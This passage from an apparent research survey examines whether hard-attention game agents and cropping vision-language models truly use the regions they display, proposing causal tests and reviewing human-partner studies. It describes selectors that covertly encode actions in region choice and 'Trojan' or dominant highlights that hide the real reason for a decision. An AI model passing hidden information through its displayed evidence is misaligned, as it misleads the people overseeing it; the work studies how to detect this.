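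A saliency map of the action module can show which of the 441 pixels in the chosen region affected the action. If the map is dark everywhere but the action changes with the region's number, the choice of region likely encodes information about the action. A dark map alone is weaker evidence, because the region may contain two cues, either of which is enough to produce the action.

### Attribution to learned features

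All these maps show which parts of the image an output is sensitive to, but not what the network detects there. A bright spot on the bomb could mean that the network responds to its shape, its colour or the empty space beside it. To distinguish these, researchers can divide the output among the features in a hidden layer instead of among the pixels. They can then group features that tend to contribute together, find the image patches that activate each group most strongly, and label the group by what those patches have in common. The resulting map shows where something affected the output and what kind of thing it was.

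For an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, this method found groups that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To test the buzzsaw label, researchers edited the network's weights to remove that group's influence. The agent then hit buzzsaws much more often but failed for other reasons about as often as before. It still avoided buzzsaws better than when they were invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Applied to a selector, the method could help show whether a box landed on region 10 because of the bomb or the edge of an explosion.

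## How to test what a chosen region reveals

In the two-step form, the action module computes its probabilities $A(a \mid c, l, m)$ from a crop $c$, a region's number $l$ and a memory $m$. In normal play all three come from the same moment of the same game, but a researcher with access to the network can change one and keep the other two. Five such tests separate the ways information can reach the action.

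| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What to measure | If it changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pixels outside the region | Region, crop, memory | Action probabilities | Something leaks past the crop | The wiring is as described |
| 2 | The same pixels, with the selector free | Memory | Region and action probabilities | Those pixels affect the choice of region | No sign that they matter on this frame |
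| 3 | The crop, blanked or swapped | Region's number, memory | Action probabilities | The module uses the crop | The number or the memory is enough |
| 4 | The region's number | Crop, memory | Action probabilities | The module uses the location | The crop or the memory is enough |
| 5 | The memory | Crop, region's number | Action probabilities | Earlier frames matter | The current input is enough |

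It is better to compare probabilities than sampled actions, because a random draw can change the action by itself. A simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences,

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\,p_{\text{before}}(a) - p_{\text{after}}(a)\,\right|,$$

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the two sets of likely actions have nothing in common.

Test 1 checks that the crop is the action module's only visual input from this frame, which the later tests assume. In this test, $d$ must be exactly 0, even if the researcher fills the rest of the screen with noise. Any other value means that the module receives information from outside the box, as it would in Sorokin and colleagues' agent, where the features for one location come from a much wider area.

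Test 2 shows what the selector responds to. In the shooting game, erasing the enemy in region 3 changed the selector's choices enough to give $d = 0.14$ for the whole policy. Test 2 is also the only one of the five that can reveal the enemy's influence in the maze, where the agent flees to an exit but never selects the enemy. Removing the enemy would move the box from the exit to the treasure. If the selector chooses before the frame arrives, the test again requires editing an earlier frame.

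For test 3, the researcher could give the action module a bomb-free crop of region 10 from another frame. If "right" stays at 0.80 for many such crops, the bomb's pixels did not produce that value. In designs like that of Mnih and colleagues, the network writes the crop into memory before it computes the action, so the researcher has to restore the memory from before that step and repeat the update with the new crop. Otherwise the original bomb is still in the memory, and the crop will look less important than it is.

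Test 4 keeps the crop with the bomb but changes the region number from 10 to 11, which changes the action from "right" to "fire" under the column code. An agent that doesn't use such a code may also change its action, because a bomb in region 11 is no longer directly above the ship. A changed action in test 4 is therefore ambiguous unless test 3 has shown that the crop makes no difference.

Some designs allow only one of these two tests. AttentionAgent passes no crop to its controller, so only the positions can be changed. In the version retrained on a noisy background, a researcher could rearrange the positions without changing how many fall on each side of the screen. If the car still drove well, its controller would be using the left-right count rather than the outline of the road. The action module of Querido and colleagues receives no coordinates, so test 4 does not apply to it.

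For test 5, a memory from a similar moment in another episode is a better replacement than a list of zeros, which the network normally has only at the start of a game. If the selector and the action module have separate memories, each needs its own test. Changing two channels at once is also useful, because the crop and the memory may both contain the bomb's position.

### Dividing the information between location and crop

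The tests examine single decisions. To summarise many of them, a researcher can measure how much information the location and the crop provide about the action:

$$I(\text{action}; \text{crop}, \text{location} \mid \text{memory}) = I(\text{action}; \text{location} \mid \text{memory}) + I(\text{action}; \text{crop} \mid \text{location}, \text{memory}).$$

The left-hand side measures how much the crop and the location together reduce uncertainty about the action, given the memory. The first term on the right is the reduction from the location alone, and the second is the further reduction from the crop once the location is known. This equation is the chain rule for mutual information, so it holds for every policy.

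In an example with invented numbers, every frame of the shooting game contains exactly one object, equally likely to be in any of the 16 regions. The object is a bomb half the time, an enemy a quarter of the time and a friendly ship a quarter of the time. Two agents take the same action as each other on every frame. They move away from a bomb (right if it is in the left half of the screen, left if in the right half), fire at an enemy and wait if the object is a friendly ship. The memory is the same throughout.

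The first agent's selector works out the action from the whole frame and encodes it with the column code, picking a random region in the matching column. The second agent's selector always picks the region with the object, and its action module chooses the action from the crop and the region's number.

All four actions are equally common, so the uncertainty about the action is 2 bits for both agents. For the encoding agent, knowing the region removes all of that uncertainty. For the other agent, if the region is in the left half, the action is "right" with probability 1/2, "fire" with probability 1/4, and "wait" with probability 1/4. The remaining uncertainty is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, which the crop then removes.

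| Bits | Encoding agent | Agent that uses the crop |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the action | 2 | 2 |
| Uncertainty once the region is known | 0 | 1.5 |
| Uncertainty once the crop is known too | 0 | 0 |
| **Information from the location** | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Information from the crop, given the location** | 0 | 1.5 |

The second agent's location term is positive because the side of the screen is a good reason to move one way or the other, so a positive location term alone is not evidence of encoding. A positive crop term doesn't rule out encoding either. In the maze, if the four situations are equally common and the exit and treasure never move, the location and the crop provide 1 bit each, and neither number indicates that the enemy is involved.

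A crop term of zero can also be misleading when it is calculated only from recorded play. Suppose region 10 always contains a bomb when the selector picks it, and region 3 always contains an enemy. The crop then adds no information beyond the location, even if the action module depends entirely on the crop. Test 3 can distinguish dependence on the crop from dependence on the location because it breaks the link between them.

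To calculate the crop term, let $\bar{A}(a \mid l, m)$ be the average of the action module's output over all the crops that occur with region $l$ and memory $m$. Then

$$I(\text{action}; \text{crop} \mid \text{location}, \text{memory}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a A(a \mid c, l, m)\, \log_2 \frac{A(a \mid c, l, m)}{\bar{A}(a \mid l, m)}\right].$$

For the second agent, a bomb contributes 1 bit and an enemy or a friendly ship contributes 2, which again averages 1.5 bits. The network supplies $A$ directly, so only $\bar{A}$ needs estimating. This is still difficult, because a memory of 256 numbers almost never takes exactly the same values twice. The researcher therefore has to train a model to predict the average.

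### Combinations the action module never met

The main objection to tests 3, 4 and 5 is that they may give the action module a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. For example, if bombs never fall in the top row, the module would never have received a crop with a bomb together with the number 3. Its output could then be arbitrary, and a change in the action would be weak evidence of how the policy normally decides.

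An unchanged action is easier to interpret than a changed one. If the action stays the same across a wide range of crops, both ordinary and strange, the module is not using the crop at that moment. When the action changes, crops taken from real frames are better evidence than black squares.

Even a region taken from a real frame can still be an input that the action module never received in training. Suppose the selector picks region 10 only when it contains a bomb. The region is empty on many frames, but the selector never passes it to the module on those frames. To find out whether the module needs the bomb, the researcher has to give it the empty region anyway.

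Jethani and colleagues offer a way round this with EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on randomly chosen inputs. For each training example, a coin toss decides whether each input $x_i$ stays visible. The evaluator $q$ learns to predict the label $y$ from whatever is left, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x, y}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log q(y \mid x_r)\right],$$

where $r$ is the random selection and $x_r$ the visible inputs. A perfectly trained evaluator gives the true probability of the label for any selection, so no selection is unfamiliar to it. Because the coin tosses are independent of the image, the choice of inputs carries no information during training, and the evaluator can't learn a code. The researcher then gives it the inputs that the selector chose and measures its accuracy.

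For a policy, the evaluator could learn to predict the recorded action from one random region of each frame, given the region's crop and number. In the invented example, it would predict the second agent's actions perfectly from the regions that agent chose. Most of the regions the encoding agent chose are empty, so the evaluator would predict that agent's actions correctly about 31% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

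An evaluator retrained on only the chosen regions would miss this difference. Column 2 would always be paired with "right" in its training data, so it would learn the column code and score 100% for both agents. Jethani and colleagues make this criticism of ROAR, an earlier method that hides the unselected inputs and retrains a model on what remains. Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it also lets the new model learn whatever the selector encodes.

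### Results with EVAL-X and REAL-X

REAL-X also trains its predictor only on random selections, and it trains its selector to pick the inputs from which that predictor predicts best. Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X to check whether any benefit came from training the predictor this way. BASE-X uses the same optimisation method and penalty as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

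On handwritten digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with the independent evaluator. BASE-X fell from 92.8% to 56.9% and INVASE from 93.1% to 50.3%, while L2X, with its single pixel, dropped to about the level of guessing. The comparison with BASE-X is the most informative because it suggests that joint training caused most of the drop. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked four methods, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29. These rankings are evidence that REAL-X's selections are plausible, while the evaluator's scores help show whether the selections contain the information behind the prediction.

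EVAL-X is worse at detecting the maze problem, where the selection omits the input that determined the selection. In one artificial data set, a single number decided which of two formulas set the label. INVASE selected that number only 41% of the time, but its accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 66.8% when EVAL-X evaluated its selections. REAL-X always selected the number, and its accuracy fell from 70.1% to 68.6%. Irrelevant inputs made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

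A low score can also result from an inaccurate evaluator, because the evaluator must handle every possible selection while an ordinary predictor can specialise. Jethani and colleagues compared the evaluator with separate models trained for each selection and found similar results. The task may be harder in a game. With one object and 16 regions, only one random region in 16 contains anything useful, so the evaluator would need many more frames.

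A high score shows that the chosen region contains enough information to predict the action, but the policy's own action module may still not use that information. If a selector with a column code always finds a region with a bomb in the right column, the evaluator may score well even though the policy is still encoding. Test 3 on the policy itself is the better check for encoding.

The choice of what replaces the hidden inputs also matters. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) shows that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X are all versions of one statistical model with a selector, a predictor and a rule for filling in what the selector hides. L2X and INVASE replace hidden inputs with zeros. Senetaire and colleagues instead draw several sets of values that are plausible given the visible inputs and average the predictions, which reduced encoding and gave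 more reasonable selections in their experiments. Test 3 should likewise average results over many crops that could plausibly have appeared in region 10.

### Tests on models that crop before they answer

Published accounts of the hard-attention game agents by Mnih, Sorokin, Querido and Tang and their colleagues, and of the robot system by Zhuang and colleagues, do not report all five tests on a trained policy. The most thorough recent tests concern vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning to crop or zoom before they answer a question. These models keep the whole image, so they fail test 1 by design. Studying them is a useful trial of test 3, but the results can't be applied to policies that have only the crop.

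In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) moved and resized each crop so that it barely overlapped the original, kept the model's written reasoning, and checked whether the answer was still correct. On V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs, accuracy fell by 1.05 percentage points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner, a similar model. Neither drop was statistically significant. When the researchers kept the crops and put mistakes into the reasoning, accuracy fell by 13.09 and 8.20 points, respectively.

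The text seems to matter far more than the crop, but this design has the same problem as a policy whose memory still contains the old crop. The model wrote some of its reasoning after receiving the correct crop, and that text stayed in place, so it could still carry information from the crop. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by replacing every crop while the model was working with a random crop of the same shape from the same photograph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on V*. In the last column, the model had to answer once it had used up its 12 crops.

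| Model | No cropping | Own crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

The content of the crop made no measurable difference to DeepEyes's accuracy. The large losses of the bottom three models are harder to interpret, because these models often detected that a crop was wrong and requested another, and Mini-o3 reached the limit on 85% of questions. Forcing an answer recovered much of the loss for the two Qwen models, but the wrong crop still left them less accurate than no cropping. The loss therefore overstates how much the models normally gain from the right crop.

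The result also depended on the choice of replacement, as expected from the objection about unfamiliar inputs. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.4% with random crops and 61.8% with black ones. In one recorded case, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original photograph. A sixth model, Thyme, lost only one point with random crops, but it used its tool an average of 0.1 times per question, so there were few tool outputs to replace.

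Wang and colleagues also ran a version closer to test 3. They stopped the model just after it requested a crop, supplied either the real crop or a random one, and read off the probability of each answer. Their measure is the lead of the correct answer over the strongest wrong one, which can range from −1 to 1:

$$\text{visual evidence gain} = \text{lead with the real crop} - \text{lead with a random crop}.$$

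Everything before the crop, including the request, is identical in both cases, so the difference comes from the picture. On average, the real crop increased the lead by more than a random one did, by 0.053 for DeepEyes, 0.063 for Mini-o3 and 0.198 for Qwen3-VL-8B. In DeepEyes, the lead grew by 0.412 with the real crop and 0.359 with a random one, so about 87% of the increase occurred without the right picture.

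A model may be able to use crops even when its average gain is small. Qwen3-VL-8B was already almost certain of the correct answer before 64% of its crop requests, so those crops could add little. The average gain on the remaining requests was 0.55. Averaging over all decisions would hide this difference, and the same could happen in a game where the right action is obvious on most frames.

Zhao and colleagues found a likely reason for the result with DeepEyes. On 88% of questions, the model had stated or implied an answer before the crop arrived, and it kept that answer in 95% of those cases. When they repeated its training, its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3% as training progressed. Over the same period, it went from reporting the object in 51.7% of crops that didn't contain it to reporting it in 100%. They suspect that training included too many questions the model could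 answer from the whole image, so the reward did not depend on using the crop. This explanation doesn't fit every model, since Pixel-Reasoner settled on an answer early for only 22% of questions.

Retraining without crops avoids the objection about unfamiliar inputs. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 65,000 examples in which it requested crops but received only a text notice that the image had been skipped. It averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for a model trained on the same examples with the crops included. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a crop request is the text describing where to look and what to look for.

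Their results more clearly support a weaker conclusion, that models can do without crops on such questions. The original model averaged 73.9% when it answered directly, before this training, so neither version gained anything over it on these benchmarks. The experiment can't show that a model trained with crops ignores them, because the retrained model is a different one. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) similarly found little evidence that access to tools consistently let two agents solve more problems across four kinds of task.

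Ma and colleagues collected 269 questions that a model got wrong without the cropping tool and right after using it. Human judges and another model agreed that the crop showed what a person would have looked for in 93% of these cases for Qwen3-VL and 63% for the older Qwen2.5-VL. Ma and colleagues also examined 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after cropping. In 52 the crop was in the wrong place, and in 37 it contained the answer but the model failed to use it. A test that only checks where the crop lands would count those 37 as successes.

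Training can make models depend more on their crops. Liu and colleagues added a reward for small crops from which another model could answer the question. Moving the trained model's crops lowered its score on V* by 3.66 points, a statistically significant drop, although mistakes in its text still lowered the score by 17.8 points. Zhao and colleagues instead repeatedly chose training questions on which the correct crop improved the current model's answers. Their model, FaithTWI, correctly reported whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time. On a benchmark of very large images, it scored 77.3% with cropping and 71.5% without.

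## What human collaborators can and cannot learn from the regions

Suppose a person flies a second ship beside the agent's in the shooting game, with the agent's chosen region marked on the screen. The marked region could help the person predict the agent's next action, notice that the agent has missed something, decide when to step in, and learn the agent's strategy. Each use needs different information, and the region provides only some of it.

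None of the human studies described below showed people the regions of a hard-attention policy. Most used saliency maps, and the others used spoken or written messages, altered images or plain video, so their results may not carry over to boxes. A box is easier to read than a heat map, and the architecture guarantees something about the pixels outside it. But a single sharp box may look more like a complete explanation than a blurry map does, so people could trust it too much.

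### Four uses of a region

| Use | What the region supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | The part of the frame that the action module received | How the module responds to that crop, and what the memory holds |
| Noticing that the agent missed something | The pixels that the action module did not receive from this frame | Whether the selector responded to the object, or the memory already contains it |
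| Deciding when to step in | A possible warning, if the box stays away from an obvious danger | How good the chosen action is, and how close the alternatives were |
| Learning the strategy | A record of which regions the policy picks in which situations | The goal, the reason for each choice, and anything whose absence mattered |

In the shooting game, seeing the chosen region can help a partner predict the policy's action. The policy moves right with probability 0.61 on the frame with the bomb, so a partner who always guesses "right" is correct 61% of the time. A partner who sees the box, and knows what the action module tends to do with each crop, would guess "fire" for region 3 and "right" for the other two. These guesses are correct 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 73% of the time. The box is useful here only because the partner knows how the module tends to respond to each crop,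 which takes experience with this agent.

A partner can predict an agent's actions without understanding the agent. Under the column code, a partner who had learned the code could predict every action from the box's position, even though the picture inside the box had no effect. An agent that encodes its actions in this way may be the easiest to predict from its boxes.

The boxes can also move too quickly for a person to follow. Atari games run at 60 frames per second and agents often hold each action for four frames, so a box may last a fifteenth of a second. During play, a partner could probably use only boxes that stay in one area for a while. A replay would allow closer study, but too late to help the partner predict the agent's next action.

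How much a human partner can conclude from an object being outside the box depends on the selector. If the selector chooses each region before the frame arrives, and no glimpse (including its blurred outer patches) has included any part of an enemy since it appeared, the policy has received no pixels of that enemy, and the partner has good reason to deal with it. If the selector reads the whole frame, the enemy may already have affected the choice of region, as it does in the maze.

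The action probabilities are more useful than the box to a person deciding whether to step in. The box looks equally definite on the screen for regions 14 and 10, but the probabilities differ. When the selector samples region 14, the action module gives "right" and "wait" 0.30 each, so no action stands out. When it samples region 10, "right" gets 0.80.

### What people assume about highlighted evidence

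*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor decides from those words alone. People explain behaviour partly by attributing intentions, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they do this with models too. A highlight can therefore describe the computation correctly and still mislead a reader who attributes the wrong intention to it.

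They list six assumptions a reader could reasonably make about a highlight. They argue that a system that selects and then predicts cannot guarantee any of them if both parts train on the final task. The table restates these assumptions for a partner watching an agent's box.

| What the partner may assume | Why the box doesn't guarantee it |
|---|---|
| The picture in the box supports the action | Under a column code, the box may be empty |
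| The picture is enough to determine the action | The action module may also use the memory or the region's number |
| The box contains everything that informed the action | In the maze, the enemy determines whether the agent flees but never gets a box |
| The policy chose the box before settling on an action | A selector that reads the whole frame can work out the action first |
| The policy chose the box without regard to the action | The selector may pick whichever region will produce a certain action |
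| The policy chose the box afterwards, to support the action | The selector may not have worked out any action |

Some of these assumptions contradict each other. A reader may treat the highlighted regions as a summary made before any decision, or as evidence for a decision already made. When a policy selects regions before it predicts, the regions look like a summary, but the selector can make a hidden decision. A selector that chooses regions before the frame arrives is a partial exception, because it can't base a hidden decision on anything new in that frame.

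Jacovi and Goldberg call a highlight a "Trojan" if it carries information in a way that its reader wouldn't expect. For example, the selector can encode an action in its choice of region. It can also encode information in an arbitrary feature of the selected content, such as the number of commas in the highlighted words or, in a game, the shade of the background in the crop. The predictor can also have a default answer, which it chooses when the highlight contains nothing relevant to any other answer. In the shooting game, a box on empty space could lead the action module to wait, while the partner assumes that the agent has lost track of the game.

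To check whether highlights could work this way, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess a classifier's verdict from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. For one classifier design, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time on film reviews with two possible verdicts, and 41.4% of the time on news articles with four topics, where chance would give 25%. For another design, whose selector and predictor were trained separately, the figures were only 54.2% and 35.4%. Jacovi and Goldberg note that these results show only that the predictors could have used the positions. The same test on a game agent would be harder to interpret, since the position of a bomb is often a good reason for the agent's action.

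A "dominant selector" decides the answer for one reason but highlights a region that suggests another, like the selector that picks a bomb's region because of a bonus item. In one example, a selector classifies a film review as negative because it mentions Iran, but highlights the word "disappointed". The reader sees what looks like an innocent mistake and cannot detect the prejudice behind it.

The chosen regions could seriously mislead a human teammate. Suppose the partner's ship drifts towards the agent's from the left, and the selector responds by picking a region with a bomb, because bombs there usually make the action module move right. The partner sees a box on a bomb and a ship moving away, and concludes that the agent dodged the bomb, when the partner's own flying caused the move. The partner would then expect the agent to hold its position whenever there are no bombs, and could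 repeatedly push it off course without realising.

The proposed remedy reverses the order. The predictor first decides from the full input, and a selector then finds a highlight from which the same predictor reaches the same decision. The highlight can't have caused the decision, so a reader can safely treat it as supporting evidence. In the shooting game, the policy would choose "right" from the whole screen, then check that region 10 alone also leads to "right" before drawing a box around it.

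This would give up the guarantee that makes hard attention distinctive, because the action module would receive the whole screen. The partner would know that the boxed picture is sufficient for the action, but not that the rest of the screen had no direct effect on it. Several regions might also pass the check. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest choosing evidence that explains why the model gave its answer rather than a particular alternative, since that is usually what people want to know. A partner might ask why the ship moved right instead of firing, and a single box doesn't show which alternative it addresses.

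### Studies of people watching game agents

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested what 124 people without AI training learned about an agent in a simple strategy game. The agent had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. Participants first predicted its choice, then saw the choice with one of four displays: no explanation, saliency maps, bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, or both. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

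People who saw both the maps and the bars scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005). The difference between everyone who saw the bars and everyone who didn't was also significant (p = .012), but the same difference for the maps was not (p = .086). The bars helped people understand what the agent was trying to achieve, which a region can't show. All eight participants who noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its allies, even when it was attacking enemies, had seen the bars.

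The maps may have helped people notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen maps. But about half of all participants had seen them, so chance alone would produce ten or more out of 15 about 15% of the time.

Neither display consistently improved predictions. At two decision points, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. At three others, people with both displays did worst and people with neither did best. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Participants made each prediction before they saw the map for that decision, so the study tested what they had learned from earlier maps. It did not test whether showing a box before the action would help.

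Anderson and colleagues told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". People would be even more tempted to think of a box this way, but the comparison would be misleading if the selector processes the whole frame before placing the box.

Iyer and colleagues tested whether seeing object saliency maps before an agent acts helps people predict its action. Forty people watched short clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, each ending where it had to make a crucial choice of direction. Half then saw three frames from the clip as screenshots, and the other half saw the same frames as saliency maps. The map group predicted the next direction correctly 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant.

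The averages hide large differences between clips. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets, and it went down. In the screenshot group, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down. The map seems to have corrected an assumption about what the agent valued. On another clip, the screenshot group did significantly better. The maps left out the walls and didn't clearly identify the objects. A box on the ordinary screen would keep both visible, but it wouldn't show whether each object raised or lowered the predicted return, as the maps' shading did.

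In a separate task, the same participants judged whether a set of maps came from the clip they had just watched. They were right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they improved with practice, from 56.5% in the first half of the task to 65.5% in the second.

The clearest success was in helping people find a fault in an agent. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which had learned to rely on added pixels that showed an expert's action. From the plain videos, 67.7% of the students thought this agent mainly used the ball. After seeing the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% said it was attending to the added pixels. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the change could come from a second viewing, but the added pixels were probably hard to suspect without the maps.

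Hard attention might reveal the same kind of fault if the box kept returning to the hint pixels. It might also hide the fault completely, because a selector that processes the whole frame could detect the hint and encode the expert's action in its choice among regions that contain the ball. The students would then see an agent that appears to follow the ball.

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) tried to explain strategies over longer periods by summarising the play of Pacman agents in short videos. Some videos showed random moments and others showed moments that an algorithm had picked as important and varied. The researchers made both kinds with and without saliency maps. Participants compared agents and analysed individual agents' behaviour. Huber and colleagues report both benefits and limitations of adding the maps. Their design suggests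 that, for boxes too, the choice of moments to show may matter as much as what the interface draws on them.

A later paper, *GANterfactual-RL* by Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), describes saliency maps for visual agents as hard for end users to understand and offers altered frames instead. A network learns to change a frame as little as possible while making the agent choose a different action. In one example, Pacman takes a long route to a pill. When the network removes a nearby ghost from the frame, the agent takes the short route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost. In a user study, this method helped people analyse agents' strategies more than the other methods tested did.

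An altered frame shows what would have led the policy to another action, which is one of the things a region doesn't show. It could also be displayed alongside the box to show a partner that an enemy mattered even though the enemy was never boxed.

### Working with an agent in real time

Watching an agent is easier than playing alongside it. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested explanations in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game that a person and an agent play together. One part of the agent picks one of 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries it out. An interface can display the chosen subtask directly, just as it can display the region chosen by hard attention.

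The study used the same agent and the same messages in both formats. Fourteen participants read the messages as text, ten heard them as speech, and another 14 received no explanations. Each person played four 80-second sessions. Those with explanations averaged 114 points and those without averaged 125, a difference that was not significant (p = .136). The study had too few participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about 25 points lower with explanations to about four points higher, so the study does not establish whether explanations hurt performance.

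Scores rose by 11.2 points per session with speech, 8.0 with text and 5.4 without explanations. These differences weren't significant either, though they could mean that explanations help people adapt faster. Nearly all participants were experienced gamers, who may have needed little help to find a good strategy.

The practical problems may be more informative than the scores. In a pilot, displaying every choice of subtask overwhelmed people, so Fernandes and Sardinha limited messages to moments that mattered for coordination, at least six seconds apart. Several people in the text group still didn't notice the messages until later sessions. The agent also sometimes switched subtasks halfway through, contradicting what it had just announced. A box that moves every few frames would probably cause similar problems. It might be better to show the box only when it moves to a new object or when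 the two players are about to get in each other's way.

People also form theories about agents without being given any explanation. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed people videos of agents that were still learning and asked what they thought was happening. They interviewed nine people, then collected 816 written answers from another 34 about a cleaning robot and a robot arm. Observers saw the agents as having goals, knowledge, and ways of making decisions and learning. One interviewee thought that an agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety.

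The participants gave estimates of how well each robot had learned its task that roughly followed its actual progress, but they often described its behaviour in terms of human planning, such as calculating a route. A partner who already thinks an agent is being careful will probably interpret a box on an enemy as caution, even though the agent may be about to attack. Expertise doesn't fully protect against this. Atrey and colleagues found researchers reasoning in a similar way, from a saliency pattern and some behaviour back to what the agent must have learned.

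### Agents' regions and human gaze

One way to judge a region is to check whether a person would have looked there. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared blur-based saliency maps of PPO agents with the predicted gaze of expert players in six Atari games. The correlation was 0.170 for untrained networks and rose to 0.320 with training, so more than half of the final agreement existed before the agents had learned anything. Guo and colleagues attribute this early agreement to untrained networks' sensitivity to visual features such as contrast.

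Similarity to human gaze rose with game score during training, with an average correlation of 0.81. Both tend to increase as an agent learns, so this is weak evidence that one causes the other. Across agents trained with different algorithms, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.63, excluding Montezuma's Revenge, where most of the algorithms scored zero.

The results most relevant to a human partner deciding when to step in come from the frames just before an agent lost a life. Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps matched human gaze less than usual before a failure, often because the agent didn't respond to an enemy that a person would have looked at. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps matched human gaze more than usual before a failure. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, the map highlighted the player and the ghost, much as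 human gaze would, but the agent still ran into the ghost.

A partner who stepped in only when the agent's focus looked wrong would therefore catch some of the failures in Montezuma's Revenge and miss many in Ms. Pac-Man. A box placed where a human would look could even delay the partner's reaction by making the agent seem to have the danger under control.

A difference from human gaze isn't always a fault either. People can look at an oxygen gauge once and remember it, or watch an object without looking straight at it. Eye tracking doesn't record this memory or peripheral vision. An agent may have to process the gauge repeatedly to get the same information, and its map would then differ from a person's gaze even if both used the gauge equally well.

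In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) tried to get past this limit by using people's actions instead of their eye movements. They trained one network to mask most of the frame and another to predict the player's action from what was left. They did this separately for human players and trained agents, then measured how well the masks agreed with predicted human gaze, using a score where 1 means no better than random.

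| Mask | Agreement with human gaze |
|---|---|
| From human play | 3.75 |
| From agents' play | 3.25 |
| Fixed area in the centre of the screen | 2.92 |

Human masks did not differ significantly from agent masks (p = .065) or from the fixed area (p = .159). In the driving game Enduro, the fixed area beat the human masks by 5.05 to 3.36. An agent's boxes can easily agree with gaze when people mostly look at the middle of the screen, so any claim that the boxes are human-like needs a comparison with a fixed area.

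Krauss and Yairi then trained new agents on masked frames. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of an agent that sees the full frame, agents trained with masks from human actions scored 1.10, which wasn't significantly better than seeing the full frame. Agents trained with masks from human gaze scored only 0.52, though these masks left the same share of the image visible on average. In this setup, the places where people looked didn't contain enough information for an agent to play well.

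If a hard selector is trained to imitate human gaze and the gaze regions leave out something the policy needs, training on the return may favour passing the missing information through the choice of region. Krauss and Yairi point out a related weakness in the masks from human actions. The network processes the whole frame before masking it, so the parts it hides can still influence which parts it keeps.

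### Training agents to highlight what people expect

Concept-PPO, which Ji, Li and colleagues describe in *Learning to Explain*, learns its highlights from people directly. The researchers annotated game frames with the objects they wanted the agent to use and trained a separate network to predict such annotations on new frames. During training, the agent then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \psi\, L_{\text{expl}},$$

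where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual loss for learning to play, $L_{\text{expl}}$ measures how far the agent's highlights are from the predicted annotations, and $\psi$ sets the balance between them. The resulting agent marks patches of the screen and labels them with concepts such as "player" or "ball".

There is a good case for this approach because a partner can check a familiar highlight quickly, and two players who divide the screen into the same objects can coordinate more easily. The guidance may also improve play. Concept-PPO's average score was higher than ordinary PPO's in five of six Atari games (for example, 28,200 against 17,000 in BattleZone) and about the same in Pong. These averages come from only five test episodes per game.

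Ji and colleagues also asked 30 people to compare Concept-PPO's highlights with two kinds of saliency map and with the attention maps of Mott and colleagues' agent. More than 70% preferred Concept-PPO in Pong and Space Invaders, and more than 80% did in BattleZone. The researchers then listed the objects that most participants considered important and the objects that most thought the agent was focusing on. The number of objects on both lists divided by the number on either list was 1 for Pong and Space Invaders and 0.67 for BattleZone.

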